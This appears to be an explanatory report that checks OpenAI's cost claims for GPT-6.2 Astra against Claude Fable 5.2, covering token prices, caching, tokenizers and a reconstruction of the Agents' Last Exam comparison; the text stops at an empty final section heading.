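# OpenAI's cost and token-efficiency claims for GPT-6.2 Astra against Claude Fable 5.2: what was claimed and how to check it

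## What OpenAI claimed, and the terms needed to read it

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are large language models that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. In its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI presents Astra as the model "for your hardest projects" and Sol as an efficient, versatile model for everyday work. Subscribers can use both in ChatGPT Work, which takes on whole office projects, and in Codex, a programming tool. Developers can use them through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model, and pay by use. Astra's predecessor is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September. OpenAI had planned to release a 6.1 version in October but scrapped it after internal tests found that it fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards, according to Rojas in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

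Claude Fable 5.2 is a general-purpose model that the AI company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra. Its sister model, Mythos 5.2, handles cybersecurity work. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut its prices by 20% with the release. That made Fable 5.2 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) treats the launch as a move in a price war. OpenAI closed the gap with GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same list price as Fable 5.2 for input and output.

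OpenAI also said that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work, Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost. Either model could plausibly win a given test, since the two are close in overall quality. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked Fable 5.2 first and Astra second on its overall index. The twentyfold difference in cost is much more surprising because the two models have equal prices, and understanding it requires a few terms.

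### Tokens, caching, effort and the bill for a task

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. A common word such as "invoice" is usually a single token, while a rarer one such as "indemnification" splits into several. In English, 1,000 tokens is very roughly 750 words. Companies split text differently, so a document that is 50,000 tokens for one company's model can be somewhat more or fewer for another's. A provider's list price is its standard published rate per million tokens.

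Suppose a firm asks Astra to read a 50,000-token supply contract and write a one-page memo on its risks. (The token counts are invented; the prices are Astra's.) The contract is input, billed at $8 per million tokens, so reading it once costs 40 cents. The text the model generates is output, billed at $40 per million. The memo may be only 600 tokens long, but the model reasons before it writes, and the provider bills that reasoning as output too. If the reasoning takes 9,400 tokens, the firm pays another 40 cents for 10,000 output tokens, nearly all of it for reasoning that isn't in the memo.

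An agent, meaning a model that works through a job in many steps with the help of tools, usually reads the contract more than once. Each step is a new request, and the software usually resends the earlier material. Ten steps would mean ten readings, which would cost $4.00 at the full input rate. Cached input is text that the provider stores from an earlier request and charges less for when the model rereads it. Astra's rate for cached input is $0.40 per million tokens, so the nine rereadings cost 18 cents in all, and the ten readings together cost 58 cents.

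The user also chooses how much the model reasons, through effort settings with names such as High, Xhigh and Max. If moving from High to Max raises the output on the contract job from 10,000 tokens to 40,000, the output cost rises from 40 cents to $1.60, and the memo may or may not be better.

Cost also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, manages its memory and runs it through a task. If one harness sent the full contract at every step and another sent only the clauses in question, the firm would get quite different bills for the same model at the same effort setting.

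Cost per task is the average bill for one attempt at a task in a test. The contract job at the lower effort setting costs 98 cents, with 58 for input and 40 for output. Cost per solved task is total spending divided by the number of tasks the model completed correctly. If the firm runs 100 such contracts for $98 and 70 of the memos are right, each correct memo costs $1.40. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. A model that costs half as much per attempt but gets a quarter as many tasks right costs twice as much per solved task.

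These settings can greatly change what a job costs. With the same model and list price, the 98-cent job costs $4.40 without the cache and $2.18 at the higher effort setting. *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, an article in the trade publication eWeek about the previous pair of models, noted that two published comparisons had reached contradictory findings on cost. It attributed the contradiction to the shape of the prompts, the effort setting, the harness and how often the cache was used, and concluded that "There's only a cheaper model for a specific job." The same caution applies to OpenAI's claims, each of which concerns a specific job.

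### The claims

The table below follows the summary of the announcement in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The figures are OpenAI's, except in the row on Harvey's own evaluation, which is based on a statement by Niko Grupen, head of applied research at Harvey, a company that sells AI software to lawyers.

| Test (and OpenAI model tested) | Compared with | Difference in score | Difference in cost or tokens |
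|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (Astra) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.5 points higher | 5% of the cost |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, legal assignments (Astra) | Claude Fable 5.2 | More than double the pass rate | About one-sixth of the cost |
| Agents' Last Exam (Astra) | GPT-6 Astra | 5.2 points higher | Less than a third of the cost |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, scientific research tasks (Astra) | GPT-6 Astra | 9 percentage points higher | Less than a third of the cost |
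| Harvey's own evaluation, Legal Agent Benchmark (Astra) | GPT-6 Astra | More than three times as many tasks completed | 34.5% fewer output tokens |
| FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real codebases (Sol) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Within 0.5 points | About one-fifth of the cost |
| LifeVal (Sol) | GPT-6 Astra | Higher | About one-seventh of the cost |

OpenAI also made two claims that are not tied to a particular test. It announced lower token prices for Astra, and it said that both new models do better work on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens" and that subscribers therefore get more done within their usage limits.

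"Astra is cheaper" could mean a lower price per token, fewer tokens per task or a lower cost per task. These are separate claims, and one can be true without all three being true.

The price claim is the simplest. GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output prices are 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, and its cached input price is 60% lower, down from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. Sol's prices did not change. Anyone can check these cuts against the price list, and they apply to every task. The claim compares Astra only with OpenAI's older model, and Astra's input and output prices are no lower than Fable 5.2's.

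A claim that a model uses fewer tokens per task is about its behaviour, so a buyer has to measure it. OpenAI's general statement covers output tokens, which cost more than input tokens but are often fewer in number. An agent can write less than its predecessor and still cost more to run because it rereads more.

Cost per task depends on both token prices and how many tokens a model uses, and the share of a saving that comes from each varies a great deal from row to row. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test from the AI company Cognition, Sol's result was one-fifth of Astra's cost, mostly because each of Sol's token prices is exactly a quarter of Astra's. Sol would have cost a quarter as much if it had used the same number of tokens of each kind, so reaching one-fifth requires only about 20% fewer tokens.

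Lower prices account for only part of GPT-6.2 Astra's saving over GPT-6 Astra. The price cut on input and output would by itself reduce the bill to 80% of the old one. Even if the whole bill were for cached input, the new prices would reduce it only to 40%. OpenAI reports less than a third, so, assuming it calculated both costs at list prices, the new model must also have used fewer tokens or taken a larger share of them from the cache. List prices for input and output account for none of the twentyfold gap with Fable 5.2, which must come entirely from token counts, caching and the way each model ran.

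### OpenAI against itself, and OpenAI against Anthropic

Five of the seven rows compare one OpenAI model with another. OpenAI can run both models in the same harness with matching settings and take the cost of each from its own records. One of the claims about Sol also has some outside support. Artificial Analysis found that Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on its index at roughly 15% of the cost per task, close to the one-seventh that OpenAI reports on LifeVal. A customer deciding whether to upgrade from GPT-6 Astra can therefore take these rows fairly seriously.

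Only two rows are relevant to a customer choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic. Astra cost one-twentieth as much as Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam and about one-sixth as much on the legal test. Because those ratios differ by a factor of more than three, on tests that OpenAI itself chose for its announcement, "5% of the cost" is a poor guess at Astra's relative cost on other kinds of work.

The two rows for Agents' Last Exam together give a rough cost for GPT-6 Astra, the older model. If GPT-6.2 Astra cost 5% of what Fable 5.2 did, and less than a third of what GPT-6 Astra did, then GPT-6 Astra cost more than 15% of what Fable 5.2 did. The figure is presumably below 20%, since otherwise OpenAI could have claimed a quarter instead of a third. The scores imply that GPT-6 Astra also finished 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5.2. So OpenAI's September model would already have matched Fable 5.2 on this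 test for around a sixth of the cost, even though its list prices were 25% higher.

This inference assumes that both rows use the same run of Astra, which seems likely but is not certain. If they do, the larger part of the gap predates GPT-6.2, because there was already a sixfold difference and the new model multiplied it by a little over three. The 5% figure would then mostly reflect how Fable 5.2 ran on Agents' Last Exam, or an efficiency that OpenAI's models have had for some time, and only secondarily what changed on 17 November.

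### The 5% claim and what the press did with it

Newsroom America reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points "at just 5% of the cost". The quoted wording is the outlet's summary of OpenAI's numbers.

- It concerns a single benchmark. OpenAI did not claim that Astra costs 5% as much as Fable 5.2 in general, and its own legal result contradicts any such reading.

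- The margin is in points on the benchmark's scale. A lead of 5.5 points could be 45.5 against 40 or 85.5 against 80, and neither of those means that the work was 5.5% better.

- The percentage is round. If OpenAI rounded to the nearest whole number, the true figure lies between 4.5% and 5.5%, which makes Fable 5.2 anywhere from 18 to 22 times as expensive.

- OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's leaderboard results leave out nine tasks that used a fallback model, a second model that answers when the requested one does not handle a request. A user might, for instance, send a question to Fable 5.2 and get the answer from a different Claude model. Leaving such tasks out makes sense if the aim is to measure Fable 5.2 alone. It also means that the published result does not cover everything a customer would have paid for, and whether the omission flatters Fable 5.2 or hurts it depends on how hard and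 how expensive those nine tasks were.

Newsroom America's account gives the 5% figure without the effort setting for either model. That is a large omission in a cost comparison, given how much changing the setting affected the contract job.

Press coverage of the claim varied in care, even within one article. The technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) put the claim in the headline of *OpenAI推出GPT-6.2 Astra和Sol* (2026), which in English reads roughly "one test beats Fable 5.2, cost only 5%". The headline omits the benchmark's name and the margin but keeps the most important detail, that the result comes from "one test". The body names the benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, and gives the 5.5-point margin, a cost of "about" 5%, and the nine excluded tasks, which the writer flags as something to watch. A shorter summary, attached to the article for search engines and link previews,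 keeps the benchmark and the margin but drops the nine tasks. The title for link previews, the version that spreads most widely, is shorter still and replaces "one test" with "benchmark".

Some outlets left out Fable 5.2. Rojas names Agents' Last Exam and reports the 5.2-point gain over GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, also compares Astra only with its predecessor but names no test, reporting that Astra reaches new highs "across professional and scientific tasks" at less than a third of the earlier model's cost per task. The plural is defensible because OpenAI reported that ratio on two tests, one professional and one scientific. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) led with the price cut, the one claim a reader can quickly confirm. Depending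 on the outlet, readers could therefore conclude that Astra was 20%, 67% or 95% cheaper. All three figures have a basis in the announcement, but they measure different things.

Keverenge also reports that people with early access complained that the new models got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks before finishing them, though they praised Astra for spotting problems that other models had missed. Both faults affect cost, and benchmark figures tend to hide them. Loops waste tokens. An attempt abandoned early costs little, so it lowers the average cost per task without adding to the number solved. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had probably missed them.

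## How to work out a task's cost from the price lists

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "Pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a completed task. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud spending, pointed out at the time that customers are still billed by the token. A buyer who wants a price per task therefore has to calculate it from the price list. The same calculation shows how much of the reported gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 could, at most, come from prices.

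### The prices

The table gives standard prices per million tokens, with prices for the faster modes in the last column. The OpenAI rows come from the company's price page, *Flagship models*, as of 21 November 2026. The main prices for Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and Franzen supplies Anthropic's cache-write prices and the row for Fable 5.1. The cache-write price is the charge for storing text so that the model can reread it at a lower price. The time after each cache-write price is how long the provider keeps the text.

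| Model | Input | Cached input | Cache write | Output | Faster modes (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $12.50 (30 minutes), $25 (12 hours) | $50 | Fast $20 / $100; Ultrafast $60 / $300 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $10 (30 minutes), $20 (12 hours) | $40 | Fast $16 / $80; Ultrafast $24 / $120 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $2.50 (30 minutes), $5 (12 hours) | $10 | Fast $4 / $20; Ultrafast $6 / $30 |
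| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $0.25 | $12.50 (5 minutes), $20 (1 hour) | $50 | None listed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $10 (5 minutes), $16 (1 hour) | $40 | Fast $16 / $80 |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same prices for input, output and the shorter cache write. Astra charges twice as much as Fable for cached input, even after a price cut that Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, rightly called great news for long agentic sessions.

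Both companies also sell slower, cheaper processing. OpenAI's batch mode halves every Astra price, and Anthropic has long offered the same discount. OpenAI also takes 30% off eligible background requests that can wait up to two hours, and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. Its introductory Ultrafast prices for the 6.2 models will double on 1 March 2027.

Where a task is processed can raise its cost slightly. Anthropic charges 10% more to keep Fable's processing in the United States, and OpenAI adds 10% for regional processing. Cloud resellers set their own rates. ModelIndex's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), which tracks prices across providers, lists Astra at $9.60 and $48 in the European Union through Microsoft's Azure, 20% above OpenAI's price. It also confirms the $10 price for cache writes.

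### The surcharge on long prompts

GPT-6 Astra launched with a surcharge on long prompts that could nearly double the cost of a request. Under the terms in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a prompt of more than 272,000 input tokens doubled the input and cache rates and raised the output rate by half for the whole request, not just for the tokens above the threshold. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for customers who use the model through Amazon's cloud, listed matching long-prompt prices of $20 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. CloudZero calculated that a request with 280,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens cost $7.10, while trimming the input to 272,000 tokens reduced the cost to $3.72.

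OpenAI has probably dropped its surcharge for long prompts. By 21 November its price page listed one set of standard rates per model, with no long-prompt rate for GPT-6.2 Astra or even GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI's *Changelog*, which dates changes to its API, had recorded no removal by 13 November, and its 29 September entry for GPT-6.1 Sol still limited the standard price to prompts of up to 272,000 tokens. If OpenAI dropped the surcharge, it most likely did so with the 6.2 launch. Anyone who regularly sends very long prompts can check by sending one and looking at the charge.

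Fable appears to have no equivalent surcharge. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, which predates Fable 5.2 but covers all recent Claude models, a 900,000-token request costs the same per token as a 9,000-token one. If OpenAI still applies its surcharge, it would make Astra more expensive relative to Fable, so it can't help explain a result in which Fable cost 20 times as much.

### The formula and a worked bill

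OpenAI describes the calculation on its help pages: apply the rate for each category of token to the number of tokens in it, then add up the results. In full, with prices per million tokens:

Cost = (fresh input × input price + cached input × cached price + cache writes × write price + output × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Fresh input here means text that the provider bills at the full rate and neither stores in the cache nor reads from it. Text that the provider stores counts only as cache writes, so it isn't charged twice.

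Some jobs also have charges that don't depend on tokens. Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session on an older model, Claude Opus 5, run through its managed agent service. The session uses 50,000 input tokens (25 cents) and 15,000 output tokens (37.5 cents). Anthropic adds 8 cents for the hour of running time, for a total of 70.5 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total falls to 52.5 cents. Both companies charge $10 per thousand web searches, plus the cost of the tokens that the model reads in the results.

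Now take an agent's job with 100,000 fresh input tokens, 2 million cached tokens and 30,000 output tokens. The large cached figure is typical of agents: twenty requests that each reread 100,000 tokens would produce it. Leaving out cache writes, the two bills are:

| Category | Tokens | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 100,000 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Cached input | 2,000,000 | $0.80 | $0.40 |
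| Output | 30,000 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Total | 2,130,000 | $2.80 | $2.40 |

If both models use the same number of tokens in each category, Fable costs 14% less than Astra on this job, entirely because its cached input is cheaper. Fable would cost about half as much on a job that consisted almost entirely of rereading cached input. GPT-6.2 Sol charges a quarter of Astra's price in every category, so this job would cost 70 cents on Sol if it used the same number of tokens.

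Cache writes can make Fable more expensive than Astra if the agent has to pause for long. Suppose the agent stores all 100,000 fresh tokens so that it can reread them. This costs $10 per million on both models, so the first line rises from 80 cents to $1.00, and the totals become $3.00 for Astra and $2.60 for Fable. But Astra keeps the text for 30 minutes at that price, and Fable keeps it for five. If the agent has to wait ten minutes for a slow test or a person's approval, Fable's stored text expires, and storing it again costs $1.00 instead of the 2 cents it would have cost to reread. Fable's one-hour write avoids this, but at $16 per million it raises the job's total to $3.20. Fable will probably still be cheaper for an agent that works without long pauses.

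### What equal prices imply about a bill 20 times as large

OpenAI's 5% result on Agents' Last Exam means that Fable's bill was about 20 times Astra's. Fable's price is no higher than Astra's in any token category, so a bill 20 times as large requires at least 20 times as many tokens in at least one category. If Fable had used fewer than 20 times as many tokens in every category, its total bill would have been less than 20 times Astra's.

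For Fable's bill to be 20 times Astra's, Fable would usually have to use more than 20 times as many tokens, because its cached input is cheaper. In the worked example, 20 times Astra's bill is $56, and Fable's bill for the same number of tokens is $2.40. Fable would therefore need about 23 times the tokens in every category, or 2.3 million fresh, 47 million cached and 700,000 output. For other jobs the multiple is between 20 and 40, depending on how much of the bill is for cached input.

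The extra tokens needn't be spread evenly. Fable's bill would reach $56 if its output alone grew to 1.37 million tokens, about 46 times Astra's 30,000, or if its cached input alone grew to 270 million tokens, 135 times Astra's. Extra output raises the bill much faster because one output token costs as much as 200 cached ones.

A change in caching can also raise the cost substantially. If the software around Fable failed to use the cache, the 2 million cached tokens would be billed as fresh input at $8 per million, and the job would cost $18.00. That is 6.4 times Astra's bill for the same total number of tokens. Fable would then need only about three times as many tokens overall to reach $56. A comparison that publishes only total tokens therefore omits the billing categories, which affect the cost as much as the number of tokens does.

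This reasoning depends on a few conditions:

- **Both models run in standard mode.** Fast mode doubles the price at either company. If someone ran Fable in Fast mode with US-only processing and Astra in batch mode, Fable's input and output prices would be 4.4 times Astra's. That would be a strange way to compare two models, and even then Fable would need about 4.5 times as many input or output tokens to produce a twentyfold gap.

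- **No surcharge raises Fable's prices.** A long-prompt surcharge on Astra would only strengthen the argument. If the worked example ran as seven requests of 300,000 input tokens each, and OpenAI applied the old terms, Astra's bill would be $5.00.

- **Cache writes cost about the same.** They do if Fable uses the five-minute write. With the one-hour write, Fable's price in that category is 1.6 times Astra's shorter write, so 12.5 times as many cache-write tokens could be enough there. The figure for every other category is still 20.

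- **Charges that don't depend on tokens are small or similar.** A hundred web searches would add $1.00 to either bill.

### Why the same text gives different token counts

Each company splits text into tokens with its own program, called a tokenizer, so the same document is billed as a different number of tokens on Astra than on Fable.

The most useful measurement comes from Playcode, a software company that counted the tokens in identical files. Anthropic's newest tokenizer produced 1.36 to 1.73 times as many tokens as OpenAI's, with TypeScript code at the top of the range. On 2 September Playcode confirmed from real bills that Fable 5.1 used this tokenizer. It estimated that Fable 5.1's prices of $10 and $50 were equivalent to OpenAI prices of $15 and $75.

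That check predates both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic used the same tokenizer for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.2 probably has it too, but Playcode's range is only an estimate for the two current models.

Older figures make Playcode's range plausible. In a comparison published by VentureBeat, the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about 16% more tokens than OpenAI's GPT-4o for English articles, 21% more for mathematics and 30% more for Python code. Playcode found that Anthropic's newest tokenizer produces about 30% more tokens from code than the previous one. If OpenAI's tokenizer has changed little since the GPT-4o comparison, the two 30% increases compound to 69%, close to the top of Playcode's range.

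If the range holds for the current models, Astra may well be cheaper than Fable for the same amount of text, even though Fable is cheaper per token. In the worked example, multiplying all of Fable's token counts by 1.36 raises its bill to $3.26, and multiplying them by 1.73 raises it to $4.15, compared with $2.80 for Astra. Fable stops being cheaper once its counts are about 17% higher.

These adjusted bills are rough because Playcode measured files, while half of Fable's $2.40 is for output, much of it reasoning that the model writes for itself. The difference may be smaller for reasoning in plain English than for TypeScript, and the models' reasoning can't be compared on identical text because each model reasons in its own words.

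The tokenizer accounts for only a small part of a twentyfold gap. In the worked example, Fable needed 23 times as many tokens as Astra. If the same text becomes 1.36 to 1.73 times as many tokens on Fable, then Fable still needed roughly 13 to 17 times as much text. That remaining difference comes from how much the models read and wrote, or from how well the cache worked.

Providers also add tokens the customer didn't write. When a developer gives a Claude model tools, Anthropic inserts instructions for using them. On Fable 5, Anthropic's default browser-control tools added about 6,600 tokens per request. Over 100 requests, that comes to about 660,000 tokens, which would cost 13 cents at Fable 5.2's cached rate or $5.28 at its full input rate.

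Word counts are an unreliable substitute for token counts. Forlini puts a token at about one and a half English words, twice the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word. A 10,000-word report would be about 6,700 tokens by Forlini's figure and 13,300 by the usual one.

### The price cuts of September to November 2026

Prices changed several times in the eleven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra's launch, so a cost comparison from September may be wrong. The last column of the table below shows what the worked example (100,000 fresh, 2 million cached and 30,000 output tokens) would cost at each set of prices.

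| Date | Model | What changed | Cost of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Cached input down 75% to $0.25; input and output stay at $10 and $50 | $3.00 (Fable 5: $4.50) |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | New model at $10 and $50, with cached input at $1.00 | $4.50 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.90 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | Cached input halved to $0.10 | $0.70 |
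| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | All standard prices down 20% | $2.40 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Input and output down 20%, cached input down 60% | $2.80 |

The first price cut was easy to miss because, as TechSpot reported, Anthropic lowered only the price of cache reads for Fable 5.1 and left its standard rates unchanged. OpenAI then halved the price of its mid-range model. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited improvements in caching and in how it runs its models, and that a spokesperson confirmed the new rates were permanent.

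For agents, the cuts to cached input prices have mattered more than the headline 20% cuts. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, input and output prices fell by 20%, but the cost of the worked example fell by 47%, from $4.50 to $2.40. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the example's cost fell by 38%.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same list prices for input and output, but Fable 5.1's price for cached input was a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's, which made it a third cheaper on the worked example. CloudZero did not account for this difference in September, when it wrote that the list prices were identical and that choosing between the two companies was therefore finally a matter of fit rather than discounts.

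## How the 5% comparison was made on Agents' Last Exam

Astra and Fable 5.2 have nearly the same prices, so a twentyfold difference in cost must come from how the two models ran. Newsroom America's account of the claim gives the 5.5-point lead and the 5% figure, but not either model's score or bill. The benchmark's paper and leaderboard contain enough information to estimate the scores, calculate a minimum for the bills, and work out whether the nine tasks missing from Fable's results could have changed the outcome.

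### What the benchmark tests

A team led from the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam with more than 250 industry experts. The team started from the US government's classification of occupations, dropped the sectors whose core work isn't digital, and sorted the rest into 55 fields in 13 industry groups (Sun, Han and colleagues, *Agents' Last Exam*, 2026). Experts then submitted completed projects that had typically taken them days or weeks. By June 2026 the pool held 1,490 tasks, 323 of which still awaited final checks.

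Each submission had to include a description, the input files, the software to use, the expected result and a way to score it. Reviewers graded submissions much as an academic conference grades papers. Engineers turned the accepted ones into runnable tests and tried them out. A committee of experts then checked that the reference answer was right and that the scoring was neither too strict nor too lenient. The team wanted each task to be a whole job. Agents' Last Exam gives applying a colour filter to a video as an example of a task that is too narrow, and moving a running cheetah into footage of another race as a suitable one, because it requires tracking, cutting out, compositing and colour matching.

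In one of the current public tasks, the agent must process genome sequencing data and list where the genome differs from a standard reference. A program compares this list with a hidden list of correct answers and scores both the share of reported differences that are real and the share of real differences that the agent found.

The agent works on a remote virtual machine, where it can type commands, write code and operate desktop software with a mouse and keyboard. It can read the input files and write to an output folder, but it can't access the reference answers. When it stops, code scores its output between 0 and 1. The code usually starts by checking a basic condition, such as whether a cutting tool's path avoids collisions. If the output fails, it scores zero; otherwise the code grades its quality. A minority of tasks, such as those that produce video clips, need a language model as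 judge, but the model answers only narrow yes-or-no questions and code adds up the answers.

This is about as objective as scoring gets for professional work, and the scoring is probably not the weak point of OpenAI's comparison.

For the June results, Sun and colleagues sorted the public tasks into three slightly overlapping tiers:

- **Near-Term** has 67 tasks that leading agents could already partly complete. The best pass rate was 38%.
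- **Full-Spectrum** has 55 tasks and covers every field at least once. The best pass rate was just under 24%.
- **Last-Exam** has the 38 hardest tasks, and most agents completed none of them.

The best overall pass rate in June was 24%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reaches 45.9% on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for a newer version of the benchmark. Models have clearly improved a lot since June, though not by exactly 22 points, because the two versions use somewhat different tasks.

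Version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam has 122 public tasks. Business and finance, computing and mathematics, and health and medicine have 19 each, and engineering has 16. Only two tasks are in law, so a lead on this benchmark is almost no evidence of how well a model would do at a law firm.

### Which points OpenAI was counting

The leaderboard ranks agents by pass rate, the share of tasks completed in full. It also reports a score, which is the average grade over all tasks, including partial credit. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, has a pass rate of 42.6% and a score of 73.1%.

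Newsroom America doesn't specify whether OpenAI's "points" measure score or pass rate, but they probably measure score. With 122 tasks, each task is worth 0.82 points of pass rate. If each model ran once, their pass rates could differ by 4.9 points (six tasks) or 5.7 points (seven tasks), but not by the 5.2 points that OpenAI reported between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra. Scores can differ by almost any amount. Pass rates could still differ by 5.2 points if they were averaged over several runs or based on a different set of tasks, so the estimates below cover both measures.

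Some variation between runs is due to chance. Sun and colleagues ran some configurations three times and found that the score on a tier usually had a standard deviation of one to three points. A 5.5-point lead over the whole benchmark is probably too large to be chance. GPT-6 Astra's implied lead of 0.3 points over Fable 5.2 is far too small to be meaningful, so the two models are best treated as tied.

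### Who ran each model, and how

OpenAI's note about the nine missing tasks refers to Fable 5.2's "leaderboard results", which suggests that OpenAI took Fable's figures from a leaderboard instead of running the model itself. OpenAI presumably ran Astra in-house, since Astra was not yet on sale. If so, the 5% figure compares tests run by different groups, and the group that tested Fable had at most eight days to do it unless Anthropic gave it early access.

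It isn't clear which leaderboard OpenAI meant. The one on Snorkel AI's site had no row for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra on 23 November, six days after the launch. It also has no column for cost, only for running time and output tokens. Snorkel AI mentions an official leaderboard whose tasks the benchmark's team keeps private so that companies can't train their models on them. OpenAI may have used that one, or an updated version of the public one.

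The table gives the likeliest version of each part of the comparison and the evidence for it.

| Part of the test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Probably OpenAI | Probably the benchmark's team or an outside group | OpenAI's reference to "leaderboard results" |
| Harness | Probably Codex | Probably Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 ran in these harnesses on version 1.1 |
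| Effort setting | Unclear | Unclear, perhaps Max | Opus 5.5 ran at Max; GPT-6 Astra's row has no setting |
| Time limit | Probably five hours per task | Probably five hours per task | The rule in Sun and colleagues |
| Cost | Probably total API charges | Probably total API charges | The method in Sun and colleagues |
| Tasks counted | Probably all | All but nine | OpenAI's note |

The five-hour time limit probably had little effect. It stopped 3.8% of runs in June, and on version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra averaged 39 minutes per task and Opus 5.5 averaged 87. The limit does cap the cost of an agent that gets stuck, so the most expensive runs would have cost more without it.

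The effort setting is the most serious gap. If Fable ran at Max and Astra at a lower setting, part of the cost difference comes from the testers' choice of settings.

Like OpenAI, other AI companies often leave such details out of their headline claims. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complained that the results published with a round of model launches in early September came with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling, and warned that comparing two such scores can easily become "an apples-to-oranges comparison". A short label can give the two most important details, the harness and the effort level. The coding results in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), for example, are labelled "Codex harness at max effort".

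### Estimating the scores and the bills

If OpenAI measured GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement against the GPT-6 Astra result on the public leaderboard, the other two results can be calculated from OpenAI's margins. The costs in the table are minimums.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, if the margins refer to score | 73.1% (measured) | 78.3% | 72.8% |
| Pass rate, if the margins refer to pass rate | 42.6% (measured) | 47.8% | 42.3% |
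| Total cost for 122 tasks | At least $255 | At least $64 | At least $1,275 |
| Cost per task | At least $2.09 | At least $0.52 | At least $10.45 |

GPT-6.2 Astra would top the leaderboard on either measure, above Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 77.4% and pass rate of 45.9%. That fits OpenAI's description of the model as a new standard for professional work.

The minimum costs are based on the 5.1 million output tokens that Snorkel AI lists for GPT-6 Astra, which cost $255 at $50 per million. OpenAI's two claims about this benchmark imply that GPT-6 Astra cost about 15% to 20% as much as Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 therefore cost at least five times $255, or $1,275, and 5% of that is $64.

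The actual costs must be higher, because these figures leave out GPT-6 Astra's input tokens. If output made up half of GPT-6 Astra's cost, every cost in the table would double, and Fable 5.2 would have cost more than $20 per task. Fable 5 averaged about $15 per task in the June results, when Anthropic's input and output prices were 25% higher and its cached input price was five times as high. Fable 5.2 therefore probably used more tokens per task than Fable 5, which would make sense if it ran at a higher effort setting.

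Existing results make a twentyfold gap more plausible. On version 1.1, Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, produced 21.5 million output tokens when running at Max in Claude Code. That was 4.2 times as many as GPT-6 Astra produced, though Opus 5.5 completed only one more task (53 compared with 52).

GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than a third as much as GPT-6 Astra. The price cuts explain only part of that drop, so it must also have used fewer tokens, at most roughly 42% to 54% as many, depending on how much of the bill was for cached input. If its output fell in the same proportion, it produced at most 2.1 to 2.7 million output tokens, and Opus 5.5 produced at least eight to ten times as many.

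If Fable 5.2 behaved like Opus 5.5, its output alone would account for about half of the twentyfold ratio, leaving a factor of about two unexplained. Fable may have reasoned more than Opus 5.5, reread more material, or used its cache less well. None of these would be surprising in an agent that works on one task for an hour or more.

OpenAI's 5% figure is therefore believable for these runs. If the margins refer to pass rate, Astra cost 4.4% as much as Fable per fully completed task.

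### The nine tasks missing from Fable's results

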